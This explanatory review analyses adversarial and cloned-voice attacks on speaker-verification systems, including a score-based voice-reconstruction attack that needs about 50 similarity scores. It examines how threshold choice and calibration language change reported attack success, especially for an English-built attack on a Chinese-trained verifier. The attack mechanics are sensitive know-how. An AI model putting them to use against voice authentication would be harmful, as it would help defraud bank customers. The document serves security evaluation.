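# Whether adversarial voice attacks transfer across languages, and how the choice of threshold changes the answer

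## How speaker verification sets a threshold, and where language enters

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Banks, phones and voice assistants use it alongside passwords or instead of them, partly because it needs only a microphone. It tests one claimed identity, whereas speaker identification picks a voice out of a list of enrolled people. Many verifiers are text-independent, meaning the user can say any words in any language. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, date the earliest documented attack to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems by playing back a recording. Attackers now also use synthetic voices and recordings with barely audible alterations.

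One of the most widely used speech datasets for training speaker verification systems is mainly English. A bank that serves Mandarin speakers therefore has reason to ask whether an attack that works on an English-trained verifier would also work on the bank's own. The answer depends heavily on the threshold, which is the minimum score at which the system accepts a voice as a match, and on whose speech the engineers used to set it.

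### One trial, from recording to decision

Before a speaker verifier enrolls any customers, its developers train a neural network on recordings of thousands of speakers. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*. The network first learns to identify the speaker of each training recording. The developers then remove the final layer, which makes the identification, and use the output of the layer before it as the speaker embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents who is speaking. Two recordings of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, even if that person was not in the training data.

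When a new customer enrols, the system records them speaking, computes an embedding from the recording and stores it. Some systems collect several recordings and average their embeddings. Marras and colleagues found that averaging worked better than comparing a caller with each stored embedding and keeping the best match.

Later someone calls and claims to be that customer. The system computes an embedding from the call and compares it with the stored one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

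similarity score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the embeddings are more alike. Some systems also adjust the raw score against a reference group of other speakers, which is called score normalisation. The system accepts the caller if the score is at or above the threshold.

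The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, and their vocabulary is standard. NIST (2024) defines a trial as one test recording paired with the enrolment data of one claimed person. The two come from the same speaker in a genuine trial and from different speakers in an ordinary impostor trial, where the impostor does not try to imitate anyone.

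Much of the speech in the experiments below comes from two collections, VoxCeleb and CN-Celeb. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) built *VoxCeleb* from YouTube recordings of over 1,000 celebrities, and *VoxCeleb2* (2018) added more than a million utterances from over 6,000. Huh, Chung and colleagues (2024) note in *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge*, their review of five years of competitions on this data, that the speech is mainly English. For Chinese, Fan, Kang and colleagues (2019) collected recordings of 1,000 celebrities in *CN-CELEB*, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) expanded to 3,000 speakers and about 660,000 utterances in *CN-Celeb*. CN-Celeb covers eleven genres, including singing and drama, while VoxCeleb consists mostly of interviews, so switching between them changes more than the language.

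### Two errors, and two thresholds for one system

A verifier's false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of ordinary impostor trials that it accepts. Its false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine trials that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers FAR and raises FRR.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. It is a convenient single number for comparing systems, but few operators would choose that threshold, because accepting a fraudster is worse for them than rejecting a real customer.

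The other common measure puts weights on the errors. The standard detection cost at a given threshold is

C_miss · P_target · FRR + C_fa · (1 − P_target) · FAR

C_miss is the cost of rejecting a genuine speaker, C_fa is the cost of accepting an impostor, and P_target is the assumed share of trials that are genuine. The minimum detection cost (minDCF) is the lowest detection cost that any threshold gives on a set of trials.

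NIST makes the figure easier to read by dividing it by the cost of ignoring the audio altogether, that is, of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is cheaper. Take P_target = 0.01 and equal costs of 1. Rejecting everyone costs 0.01 and accepting everyone costs 0.99, so the divisor is 0.01 and the normalised cost becomes

FRR + 99 · FAR

A system that rejected every caller would have a normalised cost of 1. Accepting one impostor in a hundred adds 0.99, almost as much as rejecting every genuine caller, so the threshold that minimises this cost is strict.

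The scores below are invented. Ten genuine trials, ten ordinary impostor trials and ten attack recordings have gone through the same system.

| Kind of trial | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.59, 0.55, 0.48, 0.36 |
| Ordinary impostor | 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 |
| Attack | 0.57, 0.53, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.47, 0.46, 0.43, 0.38, 0.30 |

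Four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | FRR | FAR | FRR + 99 · FAR | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0% | 20% | 19.80 | 90% |
| 0.45 (equal error) | 10% | 10% | 10.00 | 70% |
| 0.55 (minimum cost) | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.45, one genuine speaker fails and one impostor passes, so the EER is 10%. At 0.55, two genuine speakers fail and no impostor passes, which gives the lowest cost. The network, recordings and scores are the same in every row.

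Ten impostors are far too few for a real test, because a single false acceptance already gives a FAR of 10%. The cleaned version of the standard VoxCeleb1 test list has 18,809 impostor trials, so one false acceptance adds only about 0.005 to the detection cost.

The gap between the two thresholds also follows from the formula. At the equal error threshold, FRR and FAR both equal the EER, so the normalised cost is 100 times the EER. By this measure, any system with an EER above 1% would do worse at that threshold than if it rejected everybody.

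The factor of 99 comes entirely from the assumption that genuine speakers are rare, because the two errors are weighted equally. That assumption suits a search for one voice among many recordings. Most callers to a bank are genuine, so a bank would need a different reason to use the same factor. If 99 callers in 100 were genuine, the bank would have to weight a false acceptance 9,801 times as heavily as a false rejection.

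Evaluations also use different weights. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) averaged the costs for P_target = 0.01 and 0.05, which multiply FAR by 99 and 19. The 2024 plan uses 0.01 and 0.005, or factors of 99 and 199, and *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists the updated cost parameters among that year's changes. The VoxCeleb challenges used 0.05. "The minDCF threshold" can therefore refer to different thresholds, and a reader needs P_target and the two costs to know which one an author means.

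*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which includes a short test of an English-built attack on a Chinese-trained verifier, reports thresholds in two ways. For most systems it gives cosine distances (1 minus the similarity), and the system accepts a caller who scores below the threshold. For the English-to-Chinese test it gives similarities, and the system accepts a caller who scores above the threshold. Every threshold quoted here is a similarity.

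Their appendix also prints the detection cost with P_target and 1 − P_target swapped, apparently a misprint. With P_target = 0.01, accepting everyone would give a cost of 0.01 under the swapped formula, so its minimum could never be higher than that. The values they report for their five English-language targets run from 0.077 to 0.142, which fits the normalised standard form.

### What the attacker holds

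An attack recording is one that someone has made or altered so that the system will accept it as the victim's voice. Attacks differ in what the attacker needs beforehand, and this affects how language can hinder them.

One family of attacks makes small changes to an existing recording, often of someone other than the victim. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. To find changes that raise the score, the attacker can use the target system's own network, the scores the system returns, or a surrogate model, which is the attacker's own speaker model used in place of the target. FakeBob, an earlier attack of this type, needs no recording of the victim, but by Hwang and colleagues' count it needs at least 10,000 scores from the target system. The altered recording keeps the words of the original, and therefore its language.

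An attacker using cloned speech needs a sample of the victim's voice and a speech synthesiser that can imitate it, but does not need to know anything about the verifier. Kamel and colleagues note that recent synthesisers need very little reference audio. The clone can speak any language the synthesiser supports, including ones the victim has never used with the verifier.

In the third case, the attacker has no recording of the victim, only a surrogate model, a generator that turns the surrogate's embeddings into speech, and a set of similarity scores from the target system. The attacker uses the scores to estimate the victim's embedding in the surrogate's space, then generates a matching voice. The most efficient attack in Hwang and colleagues' study works this way and uses 50 scores. It depends on the surrogate and the target giving similar scores to the same voices. On pairs of recordings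 from the VoxCeleb1 test set, the surrogate's scores differed from those of the five English-language targets by 0.07 to 0.08 on average.

The attack families overlap in practice. Some attackers add small alterations to cloned speech to try to pass both the verifier and a spoof detector, a separate model that judges whether speech is real or synthetic. Marras and colleagues tune a recording to match as many enrolled people as possible instead of a single victim, either by altering the sound directly or by adjusting the embedding that drives a voice cloner.

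### Why a success rate needs its threshold

The attack success rate is the share of attack recordings that the system accepts as the victim. Related work uses other names, such as "spoof false acceptance rate" and, for attacks on a whole population, "impersonation rate". All of these rates are defined only for a given threshold. Every attack succeeds at a threshold of −1, and almost none succeed at a threshold just below 1. In the invented table, the same ten recordings have a success rate of 70% at one defensible threshold and 10% at another.

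Real systems behave similarly. Hwang and colleagues ran their 50-score attack on a verifier called Redim-S, whose equal error threshold is a similarity of 0.34 and whose minDCF threshold is 0.45. The attack succeeded 91.65% of the time at the lower threshold and 59.83% at the higher one. On another verifier, Titanet-L, the thresholds were 0.33 and 0.48, and the success rate fell from 68.46% to 17.03%.

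Marras and colleagues compared the equal error threshold with one that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors. Against one of their systems, the tuned recordings matched an average of 97.1% of enrolled men at the equal error threshold and 38.0% at the stricter one. Before tuning, the recordings had matched 13.0% and 0.4%.

An attack success rate is informative only next to the false acceptance rate (FAR) at the same threshold, because some impostors pass without any attack. Redim-S has an EER of 1.54%, so at the EER threshold about 1.5% of ordinary impostors pass, compared with 91.65% of attacks. The FAR at the strict threshold is not published, but the reported minDCF of 0.1415 limits it. FRR cannot be negative, so 99 · FAR can be at most 0.1415 and FAR at most about 0.14%. The strict threshold therefore rejected at least 99.8% of ordinary impostors, but nearly 60% of attacks still passed, down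 from 91.65% at the EER threshold.

### Five places where language enters

Kamel and colleagues list six ways an attack can transfer: across models, datasets, tasks, recording environments, and speakers, and between synthetic and natural speech. They don't list language, which can enter a test of an attack in five places and has a different effect in each.

The surrogate model's training speech affects how it judges the similarity of two voices. If the surrogate was trained on English and the target on Chinese, they may score the same pair of voices differently, which would make an attack that relies on their agreement less likely to succeed. Speech cloned without a surrogate does not have this problem.

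The target system's training speech affects how well it tells people apart in each language. A network that has heard little English may give two English speakers similar embeddings because both differ from the speech it was trained on. An English-speaking attacker would then start closer to an English-speaking victim, regardless of the attacker's skill.

Calibration data, the recordings used to set the threshold, affect which scores are accepted but not the scores themselves. Replacing English calibration data with Chinese can therefore turn a successful attack into a failed one, or the reverse, even though the network and the recordings being scored stay the same.

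The language of the victim's enrolment matters because people sound different when they change language. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Multilingual Speaker Recognition*, built a test from VoxCeleb in which every genuine trial pairs one person speaking two languages, and every impostor trial pairs two people speaking the same one. A network with an EER of 1.17% on the standard test had 5.96% on theirs. Both kinds of trial are deliberately hard, so the figure exaggerates the error rate for a mixed population of callers. It does show that sharing a language can raise the similarity score between two strangers, and that changing language can lower the score between two recordings of the same person.

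Language also enters through the attack audio, where it can mean the language of the words spoken or of the speech used to train the voice generator, and these can differ. Hwang and colleagues trained one generator on English recordings and another on Chinese ones, but the main phrase for both was a string of greetings to voice assistants, "Hello Google, Hi Siri, Hey Bixby".

With two languages and five places there are 32 combinations, and an author could fairly call any of the 30 that mix languages a cross-lingual attack. In the NIST evaluations, a cross-lingual trial has enrolment and test speech in different languages and involves no attacker. Hwang and colleagues use "cross-lingual generalization" for rebuilding the whole experiment in Chinese and "cross-lingual attack evaluation" for tests where only the target's training speech is Chinese. They warn readers not to confuse the two.

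The table sets out their three experiments, followed by two hypothetical cases. "English" here means mostly English.

| Experiment | Surrogate's training | Target's training | Calibration | Enrolment | Attack audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | English | English | English | English | English |
| Rebuilt in Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese-trained generator, mainly an English phrase |
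| Only the target's training changed | English | Chinese | English | English | English |
| Hypothetical: English-equipped attacker, Chinese bank | English | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | English |
| Hypothetical: clone speaks the victim's second language | None | English | English | English | Chinese |

The bank in the fourth row faces an attacker with the same surrogate as in the third row, and its verifier was also trained on Chinese speech. But its customers enrolled in Chinese and its engineers set the threshold on Chinese recordings, so a success rate from the third row may not apply to it.

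## An English-built attack on a Chinese-trained verifier

The most direct test so far of whether a voice attack transfers between distant languages is about a page long, at the end of Hwang and colleagues' paper. They built every part of the attack from mostly English speech and tested it on a verifier trained only on Chinese speech. The attack succeeded 60.24% of the time at one threshold and 0.06% at another, both derived from English recordings.

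### The set-up

The surrogate model was H/ASP, a speaker network trained on VoxCeleb and VoxCeleb2. Hwang and colleagues made the voice generator by adapting YourTTS, an open-source speech synthesiser, using VoxCeleb's training recordings. The victims were the 40 celebrities in VoxCeleb's test set. The target was a ResNet34, a common type of convolutional network, trained on CN-Celeb and supplied by the open-source toolkit WeSpeaker. Hwang and colleagues chose Chinese because its sounds, tones and grammar differ greatly from those of English, and a large corpus and a ready-made model were available.

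"English-built" is a slight simplification. Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, ran a language classifier over both VoxCeleb collections and found that German and French are also well represented, so the surrogate was trained on several European languages.

The attack was the 50-score version, in which each score compares the victim's enrolled voice with one the attacker already holds. The idea comes from face recognition. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed faces from similarity scores, an attack that Hwang and colleagues say needed 100 scores. Speech posed an extra difficulty because existing synthesisers were poor at turning an embedding back into a recording with the same embedding. Most of Hwang and colleagues' paper is about a generator that does this better.

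A service that answered only "accepted" or "rejected", without returning its scores, would not supply the information that this attack uses.

### Results at two thresholds

Hwang and colleagues first ran the Chinese-trained verifier on the English test set without an attack to find its equal error and minDCF thresholds. If they used the original standard trial list, the test included 18,860 genuine and 18,860 impostor trials, according to *CN-Celeb-AV* (2023), a paper on a Chinese audio-visual dataset. They then scored the attack recordings against the same two thresholds.

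| Threshold | Ordinary impostors accepted | Genuine trials rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4246 (equal error) | 7.73% | 7.73% | 60.24% |
| 0.6484 (minDCF) | about 0.04% | 60.26% | 0.06% |

The 0.04% false acceptance rate is calculated from the paper's minDCF of 0.6428, assuming the usual weights, and is not reported in the paper itself. Subtracting the false rejection rate of 0.6026 leaves 0.0402, and dividing that by 99 gives about 0.0004. The closeness of 60.24% and 60.26% is a coincidence, since the first is a share of attacks and the second is a share of genuine trials.

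At the lower threshold, an attack recording was nearly eight times as likely to pass as an ordinary impostor. This is good evidence that the attack partly transferred to the new verifier, but a control would make it stronger. Every attack recording contains the same phrase in a synthetic voice, and a network trained on little English might give such recordings high scores whoever the victim is. Scoring each recording against the wrong victims would show whether this happened, but Hwang and colleagues do not report doing so.

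At the higher threshold, the attack succeeded 0.06% of the time, hardly more often than strangers who made no effort to fool the verifier. That is three successes if Hwang and colleagues attacked all 4,708 recordings they list for the test set. But the verifier also rejected three in five genuine trials. A bank with English-speaking customers could not use it at that setting, so the 0.06% is weak evidence of how safe a working system would be.

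But the rejection of genuine speakers explains only part of the fall. About 40% of genuine trials still cleared the 0.6484 threshold, while almost no attacks did. The generated voices resembled their victims closely enough to pass a lenient threshold, but much less closely than a second real recording usually would.

### The same attack without a change of language

The table below compares this result with those from Hwang and colleagues' main tests of the 50-score attack on five English-trained systems, and from their tests of a version rebuilt in Chinese on two Chinese systems.

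| Attack and target | EER | Success at equal error threshold | Success at minDCF threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-built, Redim-S | 1.54% | 91.65% | 59.83% |
| English-built, Redim-M | 1.31% | 85.47% | 44.33% |
| English-built, SimAMResNet34 | 1.16% | 76.23% | 34.54% |
| English-built, SimAMResNet100 | 0.76% | 62.23% | 19.86% |
| English-built, Titanet-L | 0.82% | 68.46% | 17.03% |
| Chinese-built, CAM++ | 4.70% | 71.43% | 4.08% |
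| Chinese-built, ERes2Net | 2.79% | 87.76% | 16.84% |
| English-built, Chinese-trained ResNet34 | 7.73% | 60.24% | 0.06% |

At the equal error thresholds, the attack succeeds 60.24% of the time on the Chinese-trained verifier and 62.23% on SimAMResNet100, so the change of language seems to make little difference there. But SimAMResNet100's threshold admits 0.76% of ordinary impostors, and the Chinese-trained verifier's admits ten times as many. Raising the second threshold until it admitted only 0.76% would lower the attack's success below 60.24%, though the size of the drop cannot be calculated from the published figures.

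The minDCF thresholds are more similar in strictness across systems. By the same arithmetic as before, none of the five English-trained systems can have accepted more than about 0.14% of ordinary impostors at that threshold, but the attack succeeded against them between 17% and 60% of the time. It almost never succeeded against the Chinese-trained verifier. The attack probably lost much of its strength in the transfer, but some of the drop must also come from the verifier's weakness on English. That verifier separates English speakers so poorly that a threshold high enough to keep impostors out also rejects most genuine speech, and imitations are even less likely to pass.

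The two Chinese systems come from 3D-Speaker, a toolkit from a research group at Alibaba, whose model descriptions list about 200,000 training speakers. To attack them, Hwang and colleagues replaced the English surrogate with a ResNet34 trained on CN-Celeb and retuned the generator on Chinese recordings. Each of the four success rates is consistent with a denominator of 196 attacks, which would mean 140 and 8 successes against CAM++ and 172 and 33 against ERes2Net.

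Hwang and colleagues offer these results as evidence that their framework is "language-agnostic". That describes the method fairly, because someone with enough Chinese speech can rebuild it and get similar results. But the results don't show that a finished attack transfers from one language to another. The surrogate and both targets were trained on Chinese speech, so their agreement about Chinese voices doesn't show whether an English-trained surrogate would agree with a Chinese-trained target. A bank in China could conclude that attackers with Chinese data are a threat. The only evidence on whether attackers with only English data are also a threat is the bottom row of the table.

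The Chinese-built attack helps in interpreting that row, because it shows that a steep fall between thresholds can happen within one language when the strict threshold is far above the lenient one. Against CAM++, its success rate fell from 71.43% to 4.08% between the two thresholds, with no change of language. The thresholds for CAM++ are 0.29 and 0.52, about 0.22 apart, which is also the distance between the two thresholds in the cross-language test. For Redim-S, where the attack held up best, they are only 0.11 apart.

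Hwang and colleagues do not report testing a second version of the attack against the Chinese-trained verifier. This version keeps requesting scores and adjusting the generated voice in response, while the 50-score version makes one estimate and stops. In samples of victims from the seven same-language systems, it succeeded every time at both thresholds, after an average of 200 to 1,400 scores. Because it uses the target's scores to adjust the voice, it should depend less on agreement between the surrogate and the target. The 0.06% therefore applies to an attacker who stops after 50 scores. One who continues might do much better, even at the strict threshold.

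### Why an English surrogate could work at all

The attack only needs the surrogate and the target to give similar scores to the same voices, so the two can be trained on different languages.

The method tolerates a difference in scale between the two networks' scores better than a constant offset. If one network's scores were all exactly half the other's, the estimate would still point in the right direction, and a cosine score depends only on direction. Adding the same amount to every score would distort the estimate. A change of language could plausibly cause such an offset, for instance if a Chinese-trained network scored all English speakers as somewhat similar to one another.

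Training two networks on the same language does not guarantee that their scores agree either. Hwang and colleagues compared three possible surrogates, all trained on VoxCeleb, with their five English-trained targets. Two gave scores close to the targets' own. The third, an older and less accurate design called GE2E, gave scores that differed from the targets' by about 0.29 to 0.35 on average, which is nearly as large as the equal error thresholds themselves. Network quality mattered a great deal even with the same training data. A good Chinese-trained network might agree with a good English-trained one more closely than a poor English-trained one would.

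The attack can succeed even when the estimate is inaccurate. For the five English-trained targets, the cosine between the victim's estimated and true embeddings was only 0.30 to 0.32, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet 62% to 92% of the attacks passed at the equal error threshold. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the generator helps correct the error. It has learned from the embeddings of real speech, so it tends to turn a noisy estimate into a plausible human voice. They say they have no complete theoretical account of this.

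A generator that matches the surrogate less closely can be better at deceiving a different network. One version of the generator produced speech whose embeddings, measured by the surrogate, had an average cosine of 0.90 with the originals. The final version averaged 0.84, but it succeeded against SimAMResNet100 62.23% of the time, compared with 29.21% for the closer match. The closer match had evidently picked up peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks did not share, and a network trained on Chinese might share even fewer of them.

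Neither the score differences nor the accuracy of the estimated embeddings has been published for the Chinese-trained verifier, though either would help explain the result. If the scores agreed well and the estimates were as good as before, the attack's losses must have come from the generated speech. If the scores disagreed, the English surrogate was the weak point, and an attacker could not fix that by improving the generator.

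### Do speaker embeddings ignore language?

The experiment by Hwang and colleagues shows that a network trained on Chinese can still tell many English speakers apart, and that it arranges them enough like an English-trained network does to help the attack. This is narrower than their conclusion that embeddings capture characteristics of a speaker that are "not strictly tied to linguistic content", because no speaker in the experiment switches languages. The victims' recordings are mostly English, and so is the attack audio. Other studies have better evidence on whether a person's embedding stays the same when that person switches from English to Chinese.

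Some of the evidence supports their reading. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, tested 18 speaker networks on ten women fluent in Cantonese and English. They obtained all the networks through WeSpeaker, and two were ResNet34 models trained on CN-Celeb, like the target in the attack. Recordings of the same woman scored higher on average than recordings of different women, even across languages. The difference was 0.19 within Cantonese, 0.21 within English and 0.16 across the two languages, so switching language weakened the evidence of identity by only about a fifth. Further training on Cantonese did not widen the difference.

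The recordings were four festive phrases, each one to two seconds long, so the study covers a small range of speech. Its averages combine all 18 networks, most of them trained on VoxCeleb or a related collection, so the two trained on CN-Celeb could have behaved differently without changing the averages much.

Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, found that using the same speakers in both languages removed part of the loss in accuracy, but language mismatch remained the main cause. They averaged each bilingual speaker's embeddings in each language and measured the distance between the two averages. Individual embeddings had a length of 1. The distance was 0.43 between Spanish and Galician, which sound much alike, and 0.79 between Spanish and Portuguese. The direction of the shift was also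 partly the same across Spanish–Portuguese speakers, which random variation between recordings would not produce.

Their network was an unfavourable case. They chose it because earlier work had shown that it depended strongly on language, and they trained it for speaker recognition on only 1,000 to 2,000 recordings at a time. A ResNet34 trained on the whole of CN-Celeb has been trained on far more speech to ignore whatever does not identify a speaker, so its embeddings may move less.

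Language also affects how similar two different speakers seem to a verifier. On a network trained on both VoxCeleb collections, Reuter and Jessen found that pairs of women who both spoke Mandarin had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for pairs who both spoke English. The gap suggests that the network's embeddings carry information about language, although the recordings for the two languages also came from different collections. When they trained a network on English alone, its scores followed the similarity between languages less closely. They suggest that a network trained on one language extracts less information about language in general. If the same holds for training on Chinese alone, the target in Hwang and colleagues' test may have been less sensitive to language than a multilingual verifier would be, but nobody has tested this.

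*Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) examined what several kinds of embedding encode and found a "surprisingly high sensitivity" to the words spoken. This sensitivity probably worked against the attacker, because the generated voice repeated a fixed phrase while the victims' recordings were ordinary interview speech. Matching words therefore cannot explain why 60.24% of the attacks passed.

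Together, these findings are consistent with an embedding that mostly encodes the speaker's identity and, to a lesser extent, language and words. That would allow an attack to transfer in part. The attack would probably be weaker when the victim has enrolled in Chinese and the attack audio is in English, because the attacker would also have to overcome a change of language that the experiment did not include.

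### How far one experiment reaches

Hwang and colleagues call the test exploratory and say they meant it "to spark interest". It covers one pair of languages, in one direction, with one target. Using a single target is a serious restriction because results varied widely among the five English-trained systems. At the minDCF threshold, the same attack tools succeeded three and a half times as often against Redim-S as against Titanet-L.

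The 60.24% figure is also imprecise because its thousands of recordings come from only 40 victims, and recordings of one person tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where the outcome depended entirely on the speaker, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 75%. Even that range is well above the 7.73% for ordinary impostors, but the uncertainty rules out a precise comparison with the other systems.

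None of the victims was a Chinese speaker enrolled in Chinese, so the experiment is closer to an attack on an English-speaking customer of a Chinese bank than to an attack on one of the bank's usual customers.

The training speech differed in genre as well as language. Live broadcasts make up about 440 of the 1,090 hours in the second part of CN-Celeb. Li and colleagues report that a VoxCeleb-trained system had an EER of 3.75% on another collection of celebrity speech recorded in uncontrolled conditions and 15.52% on CN-Celeb. They attribute much of the difficulty to the mixture of genres. A verifier trained on English singing, drama and live broadcasts might also have produced different results from the surrogate. Without that comparison, the weaker result cannot be attributed to the change of language alone.

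The nearest evidence for the opposite direction comes from a different kind of attack, voice cloning. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers and tested the clones on a verifier trained on VoxCeleb. Depending on the cloning system, 43.1%, 56.2% or 82.7% of the clones passed. The threshold was meant to admit only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, which is stricter than any Hwang and colleagues are known to have used.

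These clones needed 20 minutes of genuine speech from each victim and no surrogate, so they do not show whether a Chinese-trained surrogate can guide an attack on an English-trained verifier. Hong and colleagues also do not give the language of the recordings used to set their threshold. Their verifier had the same architecture as the one on which Mandarin-speaking strangers scored 0.39 on average. If the threshold was set on English speech, the true false acceptance rate among Mandarin speakers was probably well above 0.01%, and the clones would have succeeded partly because the verifier too easily accepted one Mandarin speaker as another.

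No one has tested the English-built attack on a commercial system. Hwang and colleagues say that Microsoft and Amazon had restricted such testing by early 2025. The researchers asked two smaller companies, Picovoice and Phonexia, for permission but did not get it. They expect their findings to apply to commercial products because those products use similar networks, but a deployed service may also limit the number of attempts, withhold its scores or check that a live person is speaking. The cross-language test did not include any of these defences or a spoof detector.

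Hwang and colleagues point out the limitation that most affects the two headline figures. Operators normally calibrate a Chinese-trained verifier on Chinese recordings, and Hwang and colleagues expect thresholds set that way to reflect its vulnerability more accurately. Elsewhere in their appendix, they list such thresholds for what appears to be the same network, and both are lower than the ones they used in the attack.

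## How a threshold from the wrong language misstates vulnerability

If an operator lowers a verifier's threshold, every attack recording that passed before still passes, and more may pass. The thresholds that Hwang and colleagues chose using English speech are higher than those for Chinese speech, so their results can understate how many attacks a bank would accept if its verifier were calibrated on Chinese speech.

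### How calibration data change the success rate

Suppose an attacker has made a fixed set of recordings and the verifier has scored each one against its victim. The attack success rate at a threshold t is

S(t) = (attack scores at or above t) / (all attack scores)

Raising the threshold t cannot increase the number of recordings that count as successes, so the success rate S(t) stays the same or falls. This is true of any network, language or kind of attack, provided the recordings and the enrolled voices stay the same. The success rates at two thresholds therefore bound the rate at every threshold between them.

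Calibration data affect the result only through t. Engineers might choose the threshold that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors. If impostor scores follow a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, that threshold is

t = m + 2.33 s

because 1% of a normal curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If the engineers switch to calibration recordings whose impostor scores are 0.15 higher, with the same spread, t also rises by 0.15. The attack scores have not moved, but fewer of them now reach the threshold.

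An equal error threshold also depends on the genuine trials. When genuine and impostor scores have the same spread, the threshold lies halfway between their means. If only the impostor scores rise by 0.15, the threshold rises by 0.075. If both rise by 0.15, the threshold rises by 0.15 and the EER does not change, because the two sets are as far apart as before. A verifier can therefore have the same EER in two languages and still need very different thresholds.

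Genuine scores can also fall. *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information* (Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck, 2021) found that verifiers underestimate the similarity of two recordings when one person speaks a different language in each. Calibration data with many such pairs would lower the equal error threshold.

A verifier that separates speakers well can still make very bad decisions if its threshold comes from unsuitable data. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, warn that a threshold chosen on one dataset is unlikely to suit another, even when the recording conditions seem very similar. They add that the resulting decisions can be worse on average than random ones.

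A higher threshold may not lower the success rate of an attacker who keeps requesting scores, but it does increase the number of scores the attacker needs. Against the five English-trained systems, this version of Hwang and colleagues' attack needed about 300 scores on average at the equal error thresholds and about 800 at the minDCF thresholds. The success rate of the 50-score version depends directly on the threshold.

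### The same attack at two thresholds

In this invented example, a Chinese-trained verifier gives ordinary impostors an average score of 0.10 when both people speak Chinese and 0.25 when both speak English. An attacker imitating English-speaking victims gets an average score of 0.45. All three sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. That spread is realistic, because Reuter and Jessen measured standard deviations of about 0.09 to 0.125 for pairs of strangers speaking different languages.

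The threshold that accepts 1% of impostors is 0.10 + 0.233 = 0.333 for Chinese speakers and 0.25 + 0.233 = 0.483 for English speakers. The Chinese threshold is 1.17 standard deviations below the average attack score, so 88% of attacks pass. The English threshold is 0.33 standard deviations above the average, so 37% pass.

| Calibration speech | Threshold | Chinese impostors accepted | English impostors accepted | Attacks accepted |
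|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.333 | 1% | 20% | 88% |
| English | 0.483 | 0.007% | 1% | 37% |

A bank in Shanghai that calibrates its verifier on its Chinese-speaking customers would use a threshold of 0.333 and accept 88% of attacks. A security tester who calibrates the same verifier on English recordings would report that only 37% succeed, which makes the bank look much safer than it is.

A threshold from the wrong language can also overstate vulnerability. A bank in London might buy the same verifier and set the threshold to 0.483 for its English-speaking customers. A tester who keeps the developer's Chinese threshold would report that the verifier accepts 88% of attacks, when at the bank's threshold it would accept 37%.

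The 88% also overstates the attacker's skill, because 20% of ordinary English-speaking impostors pass at the same threshold. With the usual cost weights, those false acceptances alone would give the verifier a normalised cost of about 20, whereas rejecting every caller would give a cost of 1. Ferrer and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, and it can happen to a verifier that separates English speakers fairly well.

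The invented shift of one and a half standard deviations is plausible. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) used English speech from 159 male public figures of nine nationalities to test verifiers built with VoxCeleb data. At a single threshold, one verifier accepted 8.63% of impostor trials between Indian-accented speakers, about ten times its rate for American speakers. The Indian-accented impostors' scores had shifted upwards, but the verifiers still separated speakers reasonably well across accents. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, a tenfold rise to 8.63% would mean a shift of about one standard deviation. Each nationality had only 17 to 19 speakers, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

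### Which threshold to use

A bank that wants to know what share of attacks would get through needs a test run at the threshold it uses. That threshold may be poorly suited to the attack audio, but the bank can't change it for each caller, and attackers can call in whatever language works best. For the Shanghai bank in the example, 88% of attacks would get through.

To tell whether an attack works better than doing nothing, a researcher needs to compare it with ordinary impostors whose language, enrolments and recording conditions match the attack's. The simplest way is to choose a threshold that a known share of those impostors pass. In the example, this is the English threshold, which 1% of impostors and 37% of attacks pass. The Chinese threshold would also work if the researcher reported that 20% of English-speaking impostors pass it, alongside the 88% of attacks that do.

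A similar choice arises in research on spoof detectors. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) tests detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, using one threshold per detector, taken from existing benchmarks. The paper calls separate thresholds for each language a "supervised oracle", because choosing them would require labelled recordings in every language. A single threshold is the right choice for predicting how a detector will perform when an operator uses it in a new language without such recordings.

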